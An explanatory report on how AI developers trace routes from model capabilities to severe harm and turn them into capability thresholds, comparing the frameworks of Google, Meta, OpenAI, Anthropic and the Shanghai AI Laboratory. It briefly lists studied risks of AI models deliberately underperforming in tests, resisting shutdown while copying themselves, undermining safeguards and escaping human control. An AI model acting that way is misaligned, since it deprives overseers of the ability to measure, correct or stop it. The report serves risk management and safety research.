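# Pathway analysis for severe harm from AI models: how developers trace the routes by which a capability could cause damage

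## What is pathway analysis, and why do AI developers start with it?

Pathway analysis means tracing, step by step, how something an AI model can do could lead to damage on a very large scale. The analyst identifies who would act, what they would want from the model, what else they would need, and what obstacles would remain. Companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, called "frontier" models in the industry, use it to decide which abilities count as dangerous, which tests to run and what protections a model needs. Most of them call it threat modelling, a term from computer security.

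Developers start with pathway analysis because they can learn very little about harm from a capability alone. Similarly, an inspector who precisely measured the temperature of a lit match would still know almost nothing about the danger to the building. Over a kitchen sink, the match burns out in seconds. For the building to burn, the flame has to reach something flammable, nobody in the room can have a wet towel to hand, the sprinkler has to fail, and a fire door has to be open so the fire can spread. For people to die, the alarm also has to come too late or the exits have to be blocked. If one of these conditions is missing, the fire probably stays small.

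### The basic terms

A capability is something a model can do, such as writing working software or explaining a piece of chemistry. A pathway is the whole chain from that capability to a harmful outcome, including the people, resources and conditions each step needs. A step that stops most attempts is a bottleneck. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend describing every pathway by its starting point, the conditions that must already hold, the events in between (including human actions), the barriers that might fail, and the final harm. They treat capabilities as sources of risk, and a capability score as only one input to a risk estimate.

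A threat model is a structured account of who or what could cause a given harm with a model, by which pathways, and how severe the result would be. A building, for example, needs one threat model for an arsonist and another for a faulty heater. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives a narrower definition in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It describes a systematic way to anticipate how various "threat actors" might use frontier AI to do harm, and to map the routes. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) repeats that wording.

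The word "threat" suggests an attacker, but some routes to harm have none, so *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) prefers "risk pathway modeling". Touzet and colleagues keep "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary and treat it as one branch of risk modeling. AI companies use the term more loosely, and their "threat models" include automated AI research and misbehaving models as well as terrorists and hackers. This report follows the broader usage.

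Severe harm means damage on the scale of mass casualties or very large economic loss. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gives thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe. The Forum uses a figure of tens of billions of dollars and notes that developers share no standard number.

In 2023, Anthropic added the condition that the damage would not have happened without the model. This condition is the basis of uplift, which is how much more likely or able someone is to cause harm with the model than with the tools they would otherwise have. The situation without the model is called the baseline, and it is hard to choose. According to the Forum, as of June 2025 Anthropic measured a model's pre-safeguard risk against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta counted only outcomes that existing tools, including other frontier models, could not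 already produce. A fixed baseline can penalise a careful developer for dangers that others have already introduced. But updating the baseline over time can lead to what the Forum calls "risk creep", where each new model adds a little risk, no single addition looks alarming, and the total keeps growing.

Finally, a capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer says a model could enable severe harm without added safeguards. Developers use everything described above to decide where to set it.

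### Where the practice came from

The security roots of pathway analysis date to April 1999, when two Microsoft engineers circulated a method for finding threats to the company's software while it was still being designed. In *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) sorted threats into six kinds, from impersonating a user to gaining unauthorised privileges. They also observed that sophisticated attacks have several steps, that one link is usually the weakest, and that a system is typically no safer than that link. Microsoft later built threat modelling into the process for all its products with significant security or privacy risks, as Shostack (2008) recounts in *Experiences Threat Modeling At Microsoft*. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) now defines threat modelling, in its *threat modeling* glossary entry, as a form of risk assessment that models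 both the attack and the defence of a system.

The practice of profiling the adversary before designing defenses comes from national security. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for example, uses a "design-basis threat", which its *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines as a description of an attacker's type, composition and capabilities. Certain nuclear sites must be able to defend against that attacker.

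Engineers use fault trees and event trees to study how accidents happen. Boeing credits Bell Telephone Laboratories with conceiving the fault tree in 1962, and then used it on the Minuteman missile and in aircraft design. To build a fault tree, an analyst starts with the disaster and works backwards, identifying at each stage which failures, alone or together, would be enough to cause it. An event tree works forwards from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, through the success or failure of each protection. Both methods help answer the three questions in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what happens if it does?

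With data, analysts can use the trees to estimate how often an accident will happen. Suppose a kitchen fire starts once every ten years, the sprinkler fails one time in twenty, and the fire door stands open half the time. The building then burns at a rate of 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.0025 a year, or about once in 400 years. The analyst does the same for every other way a fire could start and adds up the results. The multiplication assumes that the sprinkler and the door fail independently. If one power cut could disable both, the true rate is higher, and NRC analysts pay particular attention to problems that can disable more than one component at once.

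The nuclear industry's first big attempt at pathway analysis is a useful precedent for AI, partly because it went badly. *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), by Nuclear Regulatory Commission historian Tom Wellock, describes a three-year, $3 million project that began because officials wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. The team had to calculate the odds of a meltdown, which had never happened, from limited data. Their 1975 report presented very low probabilities with more confidence than the data justified. An outside review praised the method but harshly criticized some of the calculations, and the Commission disavowed the executive summary. Two months later, in 1979, the Three Mile Island accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator error, both of which the study had identified as significant contributors to meltdown risk. The study's list of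 routes to an accident proved more reliable than its probabilities.

Aviation moved in the same direction later. Touzet and colleagues write that, from the late 1990s, the industry shifted from checking compliance with fixed design rules towards having companies find and manage hazards themselves.

AI companies took up the idea in 2023. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed that developers write down in advance which abilities would require which protections. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, and OpenAI published a beta version of its Preparedness Framework later that year. On 21 May 2024, governments got a wider group of sixteen companies to sign up to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish safety frameworks saying when a severe risk would be intolerable. According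 to the UK government's press release, they also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later. Twelve of them had published a policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It describes threat models as the plausible routes to catastrophe that inform the policies' thresholds.

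### Google DeepMind's formulation

Version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit, gives the clearest early statement of how a developer gets from routes to thresholds. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it writes, "we identify the main paths through which a model could cause harm". It then defines each level as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess to do so".

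The document's rationale for each level shows how the method works. Google reasoned that severe cyberattacks on high-impact targets take a lot of expertise and effort, and that a model could help amateurs with the difficult steps. One level is therefore the ability to enable an amateur to carry out such an attack. People with limited skill can already attack poorly defended organisations, but they are held back by cost and scale, so another level is the ability to automate those attacks fully. The two levels describe different abilities because attackers face different obstacles on each route.

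The word "minimal" matters because if every route to a severe harm requires some ability, and a model lacks it, none of those routes is open, whatever the state of the safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps the 2024 wording nearly intact, with "main foreseeable paths" in place of "main paths" and "severe harm" in place of "harm". Under the framework, Google will treat a model that reaches none of its thresholds as acceptable to develop further and deploy, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to the harms in question.

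That inference depends on the list of paths being complete. If developers miss a path, they set no threshold and run no test for it, so a model could pass every evaluation and still be able to help someone follow that path. Google called its 2024 analysis preliminary and expected to revise it, and the list has since changed. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. By April 2026 the company had widened biosecurity to include chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, added large-scale manipulation, and combined the risk of models acting against human intentions with machine learning research. Such changes are reasonable in a young field, but they mean that "below every threshold" was a weaker assurance in 2024 than it may have sounded.

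Some developers may not start with pathway analysis. OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if there is an identifiable causal pathway to severe harm. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes the company for developing its detailed threat models only after choosing the categories.

### How AI differs from older industries

Touzet and colleagues think AI companies could borrow far more of the nuclear industry's methods than they do. The Forum, speaking for the companies, lists several reasons why those methods don't fit AI well.

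A frontier model is a general-purpose technology, so the analyst has to consider risks across everything people might use it for, with no natural place to stop. Reactor analysts have a narrower task, since a reactor has one job and they can start from a drawing of its parts. Formal standards are of limited help. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most AI risk management standards predate frontier AI and address systems built for narrow tasks. Developers also can't always remove a worrying ability, because it is often closely related to a valuable one. The Forum gives the example of biological research skill, which speeds up drug discovery but could also make it easier to develop a weapon.

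Aviation safety mostly deals with unintentional failures, but AI developers must also consider attackers, who look for opportunities to do the most damage. Touzet and colleagues point out that someone whose first hundred attempts fail will use them to design the next one. An analyst who treats the attempts as independent will therefore underestimate the chance that one eventually succeeds.

The work is harder still because developers assume abilities will keep improving, so they write these frameworks for models more capable than the ones they have. They must therefore reason about abilities nobody has yet been able to test. The Forum says this pushes them towards threat modelling and expert consultation, but it also acknowledges that analysts who look too far ahead risk speculating.

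The last difference is the shortage of accidents to learn from. This difference is easy to overstate, since the reactor engineers of the 1970s had never seen a meltdown either. But they could rely partly on records of how often components such as pumps, valves and pipes failed. AI analysts mostly have no such records for the steps in their chains. Touzet and colleagues note that data are poor even for the baseline, which is how often people would succeed without AI. The Forum says that developers often rely on experts' estimates when they put numbers on a route.

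### From route to decision

In Google's process, analysts first trace the routes to severe harm, then use them to set a threshold, which is the minimum capability a model would need to cause that harm. Evaluators run what Google calls early warning evaluations, which should show that a model is approaching the threshold before it reaches it. If a model gets close, the company prepares safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. It then assesses the residual risk, meaning the danger that remains with the safeguards in place, and decides whether to go ahead.

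Mistakes at each stage carry over to the next. If the analysts misjudge which step holds attackers back, the threshold will be based on the wrong ability, the evaluators will accurately measure that ability, and the people deciding on release will receive a reassuring result.

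## How do analysts find the routes and decide which ones matter?

Analysts can trace a pathway from either end. They can start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, and work back to what a model would have had to contribute, or start with something a model does well and ask what harm it might lead to. The Frontier Model Forum describes both approaches and says that effective threat modelling typically combines them. It doesn't argue for this at length, but the reason is fairly clear, since each approach tends to miss some things when used alone.

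### Working backward and working forward

Backward analysis follows the logic of a fault tree. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of the company's safety policy, takes this approach. Working backward helps analysts include the steps that have nothing to do with the model, and Meta points out that routes to catastrophe often involve many of these.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) works backward from the most extreme outcomes, which are human extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human agency. It examines which combinations of technical ability, human use, institutional dependence and weak safeguards could produce them. It also considers why recovery might fail. Analysts can easily overlook this question, but it matters because a society that recovers has not suffered any of the three outcomes.

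Working backward requires someone to think of the disaster first, which is its weakness. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. It argues that the central limitation of current risk analysis is that analysts cannot fill in the list of possible catastrophes, a step that comes before estimating their probabilities. It proposes generating and refining catastrophic scenarios systematically.

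Backward analysis is also better suited to simple chains of cause and effect. One common tool is the fishbone diagram, which puts the bad event at the fish's head and the possible causes along its bones. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Koessler and Schuett recommend it for highly uncertain situations but warn that it works poorly when causes reinforce each other. Their example is competition between developers. If each company shortens its testing because its rivals did, the cause can't be placed on any one bone of the diagram.

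Forward analysis can catch harms that nobody had in mind. One systematic method from engineering is the hazard and operability study, in which a team applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a process and works out what would follow. A team studying an AI assistant that handles a company's email might consider what happens if the assistant sends far more messages than intended, or none.

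With a general-purpose model, though, the branches multiply quickly and nearly all of them are harmless. Analysts have to prune them, and may well keep the ones they already know how to measure. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' frameworks concentrate on capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do), with less systematic attention to affordances (the tools and access a model has) and the setting in which it works. But skill at writing code matters much more in an agent with an administrator's password than in a chat window. Developers also tend to assess models before other companies have built products on them, so they have to guess at many of the settings.

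Analysts can use a forward search to identify disasters missing from the backward search's list, and a backward search to find which of a model's many abilities lead to anything severe. According to the Forum, analysts narrow broad catastrophic contexts to specific outcomes where a model would be useful to an adversary, then write scenarios that name the tasks, the abilities exploited and the other tools required. A pathway is worth keeping if the disaster requires something that a model can supply, or soon could.

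Neither search will find an unnoticed ability that leads to an unimagined outcome. Meta concedes in a footnote that there is always a potential for "unknown unknowns".

### The research tools

The Forum lists forecasting studies, expert consultation, workshops, tabletop exercises and historical analysis as ways to investigate a risk more deeply. It treats monitoring deployed models separately, as a way to find risks that nobody has yet listed.

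Forecasts help analysts judge how soon models will gain an ability they now lack. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, cite METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% success doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it grows eightfold in 21 months. Analysts who rule out a route because models can't sustain a long task may therefore need to redo the analysis within a year or two. But they can learn little from a general trend about when models will overcome a particular bottleneck. Meta also reports that experts disagree considerably about how abilities will develop and how soon.

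Developers consult outside specialists because people who build models rarely know first-hand what stops a would-be attacker in a laboratory or a power company's network. Some of these specialists work for governments, and Meta says it will have to involve them for certain catastrophic risks. Much of their advice may be secret, which can leave outsiders unable to check it. Specialists may also be better at describing how their field worked before AI than at predicting how AI will change it. Developers sometimes ask them for numerical estimates too, which raises other problems.

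In a workshop, the two groups can correct each other. Meta holds workshops to look for new catastrophic outcomes or new scenarios, and if they find one, its staff design new tests for it. Participants may not share a vocabulary, so preparation matters. Before a meeting on AI and cyber risk, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) commissioned three papers for participants, one of them partly about what the AI and cyber communities could learn from each other. Workshops are limited by who attends, since a room full of biosecurity experts will mostly come up with biosecurity risks.

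In a tabletop exercise, participants play out a scenario. The exercise can expose practical gaps that don't appear in a diagram, such as a warning that reaches someone with no authority to act on it. It can't show how likely the scenario is, and participants explore only the scenario the organisers wrote. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) partly addresses this second limit by varying each class of scenario along three axes. For a cyber crisis, the axes are whether anyone intended the outcome, whether access to the capability is concentrated or diffuse, and whether a human approves the consequential action. With two options on each axis, there are eight variants, so planners are less likely to prepare only for their favourite.

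Historical analogies are vivid and easy to make, and they can help analysts find questions worth asking. But analysts need other evidence to answer those questions, because they can draw almost any lesson from an analogy. In September 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks of 11 September 2001 prompted comparisons with AI. Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) recalled the "failure of imagination" that the official commission had lamented, and treated it as a reason to pay more attention to threats from new technology. A day later, Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that stories of technological doom had helped distract the United States from the growing threat of Islamist terrorism in the late 1990s, and that officials were repeating the mistake with AI.

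Monitoring shows what people actually do with a model. The Forum says some developers study this use, and also consult experts from fields outside their current list, to find less obvious sources of extreme risk. Evidence from monitoring arrives late, however. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls past deployments an important source of information about existing risks, but adds that developers may need significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

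Developers also have little view of how a model is used once other people can download and run it, which leaves a large gap in their evidence. Liu and colleagues cite figures from OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, where open-source models accounted for about a third of usage in late 2025. Public databases of AI incidents cover more developers, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that many rely on voluntary reports. The recorded incidents may be those that attracted the most attention, which aren't necessarily the most likely or the most severe.

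### Which risks survive the filters

All this produces far more possible harms than a company can test for, so developers need a rule for choosing which to keep. The Forum says safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks with four features. In April 2025 OpenAI set out five criteria, and a risk must meet all of them before the company makes the capability behind it a "Tracked Category" with its own thresholds. Meta requires a risk to meet four criteria.

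| Test | Frontier Model Forum | Meta | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a route? | A credible pathway, even if an unlikely one | A causal pathway with at least one scenario that Meta can simulate | An identifiable causal pathway |
| Can anyone measure it? | Not a separate feature | Part of the test above | Evaluations must closely track the potential for harm |
| How bad is it? | Severe harm to many people, or tens of billions of dollars in damage | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
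| Does AI add anything? | More risk than similarly effective existing tools | Impossible as described without general-purpose AI | Impossible as described without frontier AI, using tools from, for example, 2021 |
| How fast or lasting is it? | Potentially instantaneous or irreversible | Immediate, or impossible to remedy | Immediate, or impossible to remedy |

The lists are similar partly because the companies borrow from each other. OpenAI credits the first version of Meta's framework as one influence on its criteria, and both companies belong to the Forum, so their agreement is weak evidence that the criteria are right.

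There is still a decent argument for them. A developer has to act before a sudden or irreversible harm occurs because it can't correct a mistake afterward, whereas a slower harm leaves time to notice and respond. The Forum adds that governments in different countries generally acknowledge these extreme risks, while views of other AI harms may vary with culture.

A harm passes the timing test if it is either sudden or irreversible, so one that builds up over ten years still qualifies if no one can reverse the result. The test excludes harms that are both gradual and at least partly repairable. Meta acknowledges this and leaves those harms to its other safety processes.

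But people may find out whether a slow harm was reversible only when they try to reverse it. One example is institutional dependence on AI, a condition considered in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. An office that hands one task to an AI system can probably take it back. That may be impossible once thousands of offices have done the same and the staff who knew the work have retired. An analyst would not have seen an instantaneous or clearly irremediable event at any point in this process.

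Diffuse harms also fit poorly with the other tests. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect of extremists' use of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. A single translated leaflet would not come near any severity figure in the table. The total effect might, but an analyst would then have to trace a causal pathway through a very large number of small contributions.

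Requiring that AI add something new can also exclude familiar kinds of violence, since people can already commit them without AI. An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) objects to the resulting priorities. It urges AI companies to give conventional threats about as much weight as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and to hire terrorism experts.

How much this test excludes depends heavily on how the analyst describes the outcome. Under both companies' wording, an old harm can count as new if it happens on a larger scale, at a lower cost or because of someone who couldn't have caused it before. Meta, for example, lists large-scale loss through fraud, extortion and scams as a catastrophic outcome, although these are old crimes that usually hurt people one at a time. An analyst who applied the test more strictly could have classified the same outcome as diffuse harm and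 excluded it.

OpenAI's demand for measurability has the oddest effect, because the less anyone knows about how to test for a danger, the harder it is for that danger to earn a threshold. OpenAI's answer is a second list, the "Research Categories". In April 2025 it held five abilities:

- carrying out a long series of actions without human direction
- deliberately underperforming in tests
- surviving and copying itself while resisting shutdown
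- undermining safeguards
- helping to create nuclear or radiological threats

OpenAI explains that the areas on its second list either need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously or pose no direct risk but could weaken protections against other dangers. The company promised to develop threat models and tests for them, and some can trigger extra requirements for a model that is already dangerous in a tracked area. But none has its own "High" or "Critical" threshold, the levels at which OpenAI requires safeguards for tracked abilities. A company has good reason to avoid promises that depend on tests nobody can run, but an area may be on the second list as much because its risk is poorly understood as because evidence shows the risk is small.

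### Three ways to organise the work

Meta, Google and the Shanghai AI Laboratory organise the search differently, and the choice affects what they are likely to find.

Meta starts by listing eight outcomes it wants to prevent across three domains (cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and loss of control). For each outcome, it works out one or more threat scenarios and identifies the abilities that would enable each scenario. Its staff then assess whether a model could "substantially contribute" to any of the scenarios. Meta starts with outcomes because the ones worth preventing, such as mass casualties, change more slowly than the abilities of models. A list of dangerous abilities from 2024 would already look dated.

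The scheme is harder to apply to loss of control, which Meta defines as humans losing the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and being unable to regain it. The company says it can't reasonably foresee many of the harms that might follow. It therefore focuses on an earlier point, the failure of the controls, because many different routes would have to pass through it. This is sensible when the possible disasters can't all be listed, but it assumes that the analysts have picked the right controls. Outsiders can check the overall structure of Meta's analysis more easily than its details, because the company withholds the full steps of its scenarios for security reasons.

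In Google's risk identification step, analysts consider a wide range of risks, drawing on a model's characteristics, capabilities, propensities and affordances, as well as internal lists of risks, in-house expertise and outside research. They then decide which risks could be significant or severe. So far this has produced the four domains in Google's current framework, each with specific scenarios and capability levels. Google says it chose these domains based on early research and is still looking for others. The breadth of inputs should help with the neglect of affordances that Ziosi and colleagues criticize. However, the step has no pass-or-fail checklist comparable to OpenAI's, so readers can see which risks Google kept but not why it rejected others.

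The Shanghai AI Laboratory developed its scheme with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Analysts describe each threat as a combination of deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability, according to Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The project's website, AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, also sorts risks into domains by threat source. In misuse, for example, the source is a malicious person outside the system.

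Analysts can distinguish more routes to harm when they give a model's environment as much weight as its capabilities. Suppose a model is good at winning people's trust. A list of capabilities would have a single entry for this, but the harm could come from a fraudster using the model in a chat window, a fraudster running it across thousands of accounts, or the model pursuing an aim of its own.

The laboratory derives its limits from these combinations. Unacceptable outcomes become "red lines", and the concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them become "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and can be deployed routinely. In the yellow zone it needs stronger protections and controlled deployment, and in the red zone its developer should suspend development or deployment. In July 2025 the laboratory assessed 18 models in seven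 risk areas and found none in the red zone.

In those results, the laboratory gave no zone for collusion between AI agents, because it couldn't assess that risk solely from its link to a model's capability. For biological and chemical risks, it couldn't rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and it acknowledged that saying more would require detailed threat modelling. The laboratory had evidently tested the models for these risks before completing the analysis needed to interpret their scores.

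The scheme seems to help analysts notice when the environment changes. In their February 2026 update, Liu and colleagues cited the spread of autonomous agents and the growing use of open models as reasons to revise the assessment. They added tests of how agents change as they build up memories and tools, and observed agents on Moltbook, an online community where AI agents interact.

The three developers and OpenAI also differ on persuasion. Google includes harmful manipulation among its four domains, and the Shanghai laboratory tests for persuasion and placed most models in the yellow zone for it in 2025. Neither Meta's three domains nor OpenAI's Tracked Categories include it. The timing test probably explains part of the difference, since opinions usually shift gradually and can shift back. Because all four teams were looking at similar technology, their disagreement shows that applying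 the filters takes judgment.

### An outside pre-mortem

Researchers outside the companies can ask questions that a developer's framework leaves aside, including questions about the developer. A recent example is *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 15 October 2026. A pre-mortem is a form of backward analysis in which people assume that a failure has already happened and work out what led to it.

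Companies mostly use backward analysis to find the abilities a model would need. The Belfer researchers looked for decisions instead, examining current evidence on how specific mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments, at any stage of a model's life, might contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. One of them, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, said in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) that they hoped to help prevent such an attack or, failing that, to speed up an informed discussion afterwards so that it would not happen again.

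Casper defined a major event as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage. The team took these thresholds from definitions in certain AI laws. They are far lower than those in OpenAI's 2025 framework, so an attack that killed 200 people would be a major event for the Belfer team but would not, on its own, be severe harm for OpenAI.

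The pre-mortem ends with nine predictions specific enough that events could prove them wrong. Threat models are seldom tested this way. If a developer describes a possible route to disaster and nothing happens, the route may have been unrealistic, the safeguards may have worked, or attackers may not have tried yet. A prediction about how the first major attack will happen at least gives critics something to check against the facts when an attack comes.

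How much they can learn will depend on how the predictions are worded. In the interview, Casper predicted that a very large AI-enabled attack would probably involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or a poorly safeguarded closed one. After an attack, almost anyone would call the closed model's safeguards poor, so the prediction is a real test only if someone defines "poorly safeguarded" beforehand. The nine predictions also concern only cyber, biological and chemical attacks, the areas developers already watch most closely. A conventional attack planned with a model's help, which companies should take more seriously according to the Breaking Defense piece, would not test any of them.

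## How does a route to harm become a capability threshold?

A route that passes the filters only describes what might happen. To turn it into a threshold, analysts list everything the scenario requires, then cross off what the attacker already has and what anyone could get without the model. The threshold is the smallest set of model abilities that would supply the rest.

In Meta's scenario for large-scale fraud, scammers already have the motive, and messaging services and payment systems already exist. But the scammers lack labour, since somebody has to keep up each conversation, look after the accounts and move the money. The abilities Meta lists as opening this route include managing tens of thousands of realistic accounts and moving funds with very little human help. A model that can only write convincing messages would not be enough, because the scammers would still need people to manage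 the accounts and move the money.

Suppose a scheme needs five things, *a* to *e*. An amateur has *a*, and the tools available without the model supply *b*, so the model must supply *c*, *d* and *e*. A trained team that also has *c* and *d* needs only *e* from the model. Each route to the same harm has its own list of what the model must supply, and a model reaches the threshold when it can supply everything on any one list. Meta's rules likewise count a model as high risk if it could substantially contribute to a single threat scenario, however little it adds to the others.

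Analysts can put too many abilities in the set or too few. If they include one that the attacker doesn't need, a model can enable the harm while staying below the threshold. If they omit one that the attacker does need, harmless models will cross the threshold, and the developer will spend money and annoy users with safeguards against a route that nobody can yet follow.

In practice, a model may supply only half of *c*, or supply it only to users patient enough to catch its mistakes. Developers account for this by writing their misuse thresholds in terms of "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial" help, without specifying an amount in the wording.

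### Where judgement comes in

The threshold depends most on which attacker the developer assumes. There are very many amateurs, but a model has to supply nearly everything they need. Experts are few and need much less help, and some of them could cause the harm without a model.

The attacker's resources matter too, because money can buy some of the missing expertise. In a footnote, Anthropic describes one of its assumed attackers as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top international programmes. A richer attacker could hire more specialists and would need less help from the model, so the threshold for that attacker would be lower.

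Analysts must also decide how much harm counts. OpenAI sets figures for casualties and economic damage, while Google puts no number on "severe". Anthropic gave figures in 2023 but now uses "catastrophic" in what it calls the plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It covers statutory definitions in separate documents. OpenAI also has a separate document for the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which takes its definition of "systemic" risk from Californian and EU law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, so the same company can apply two definitions of unacceptable harm to one model.

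The last choice is the baseline, which determines what the analysts cross off as already available.

Anthropic set one of its thresholds before doing this work. Its early policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded that threshold to a "checkpoint" that triggers more investigation. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought those abilities, at the levels it first considered, called for the stronger safeguards.

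### Four companies' wordings

The table breaks the main misuse thresholds into their parts. It uses version 3.1 of Google's framework, OpenAI's April 2025 framework, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (in force since July 2026) and the second version of Meta's.

| Threshold | Actor | Help the model gives | Scale of harm | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift in "reference scenarios" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
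| Google: cyber | Unspecified | "Sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | More likely and more frequent terror attacks | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI: biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or the model with no human involved | Development of a highly dangerous new threat, or the full production process | Possibly millions of deaths | Unspecified |
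| OpenAI: cyber, High | Unspecified | Removal of bottlenecks to scaling up operations | Many more attacks, possibly upsetting the balance with defence | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date |
| OpenAI: cyber, Critical | The model, with at most a high-level goal from a human | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or new kinds of attack from start to finish | Possible catastrophe from a single actor | Unspecified |
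| Anthropic: known types of chemical and biological weapon | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Significant help to obtain and use a weapon | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Unspecified |
| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-resourced team | A substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists | Comparable to Covid-19 or worse | For example, the best AI models of 2023 |
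| Meta: High | Varies by scenario, from small low-skilled cells to groups with extensive resources | Deployment could "substantially contribute" to any scenario | Any of Meta's catastrophic outcomes | No frontier AI (explicit in the cyber scenarios) |
| Meta: Critical | As for High | Deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and safeguards can't fix it, or further development could substantially contribute | As for High | As for High |

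Because of these differences, developers could classify the same model differently. For example, a model might speed up a skilled, well-funded team working on a known type of weapon but be too unreliable to guide a beginner. Read literally, neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds covers this model, since one concerns people with basic training and the other concerns novel weapons. OpenAI's levels leave a similar gap. The model could count as high risk under Meta's framework, which includes a scenario for highly skilled groups and known threats. Google's classification would depend on whether the team was "medium resourced".

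One argument for leaving the gap is that a skilled team might well succeed without the model, so the uplift would be smaller. But that depends on how often skilled teams fail without the model, and Touzet and colleagues found that data on such baselines are poor.

Anthropic's table also has no row for cyberattacks, which the other three companies cover.

The companies also differ over whether a threshold should describe an ability or its effect. OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold describes something testers can watch a model do. Google's refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which its staff have to estimate from what the model does in tests and what they believe about attackers. In 2024 Google had two cyber levels that described specific abilities, more like OpenAI's, but by April 2026 a single level covered cyberattacks. The new wording is less likely to miss a dangerous model,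 because it also covers one that makes an expert much more productive, but outsiders are less able to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. Google still describes its method as finding the minimal set of capabilities, although its published cyber threshold no longer lists any.

OpenAI's thresholds are worded more concretely, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still expresses moderate concern about them, especially the cyber ones, and notes that cyber was the only category to trigger safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions).

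For AI that speeds up AI research, the baseline is a past rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level includes a model that produces a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Google compares progress with "historical rates". Anthropic looks for a doubling of the rate. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and three times the algorithmic efficiency, for a ninefold combined gain. A year at double speed fits in two such years of progress, so the gain is roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

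In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold for research acceleration would not be crossed if AI tools did a great deal of the research but something else kept overall progress no faster than before. Progress would still be dramatically faster than in a world without those tools, but Anthropic reasoned that the trend might continue instead of speeding up further. The weapons thresholds, by contrast, are based on the difference from a world without the model. The choice makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

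### Dangerous without safeguards, acceptable with them

Most of these thresholds describe a model before anyone adds safeguards. A separate threshold, for how much risk may remain with the safeguards working, determines whether the developer may release the model.

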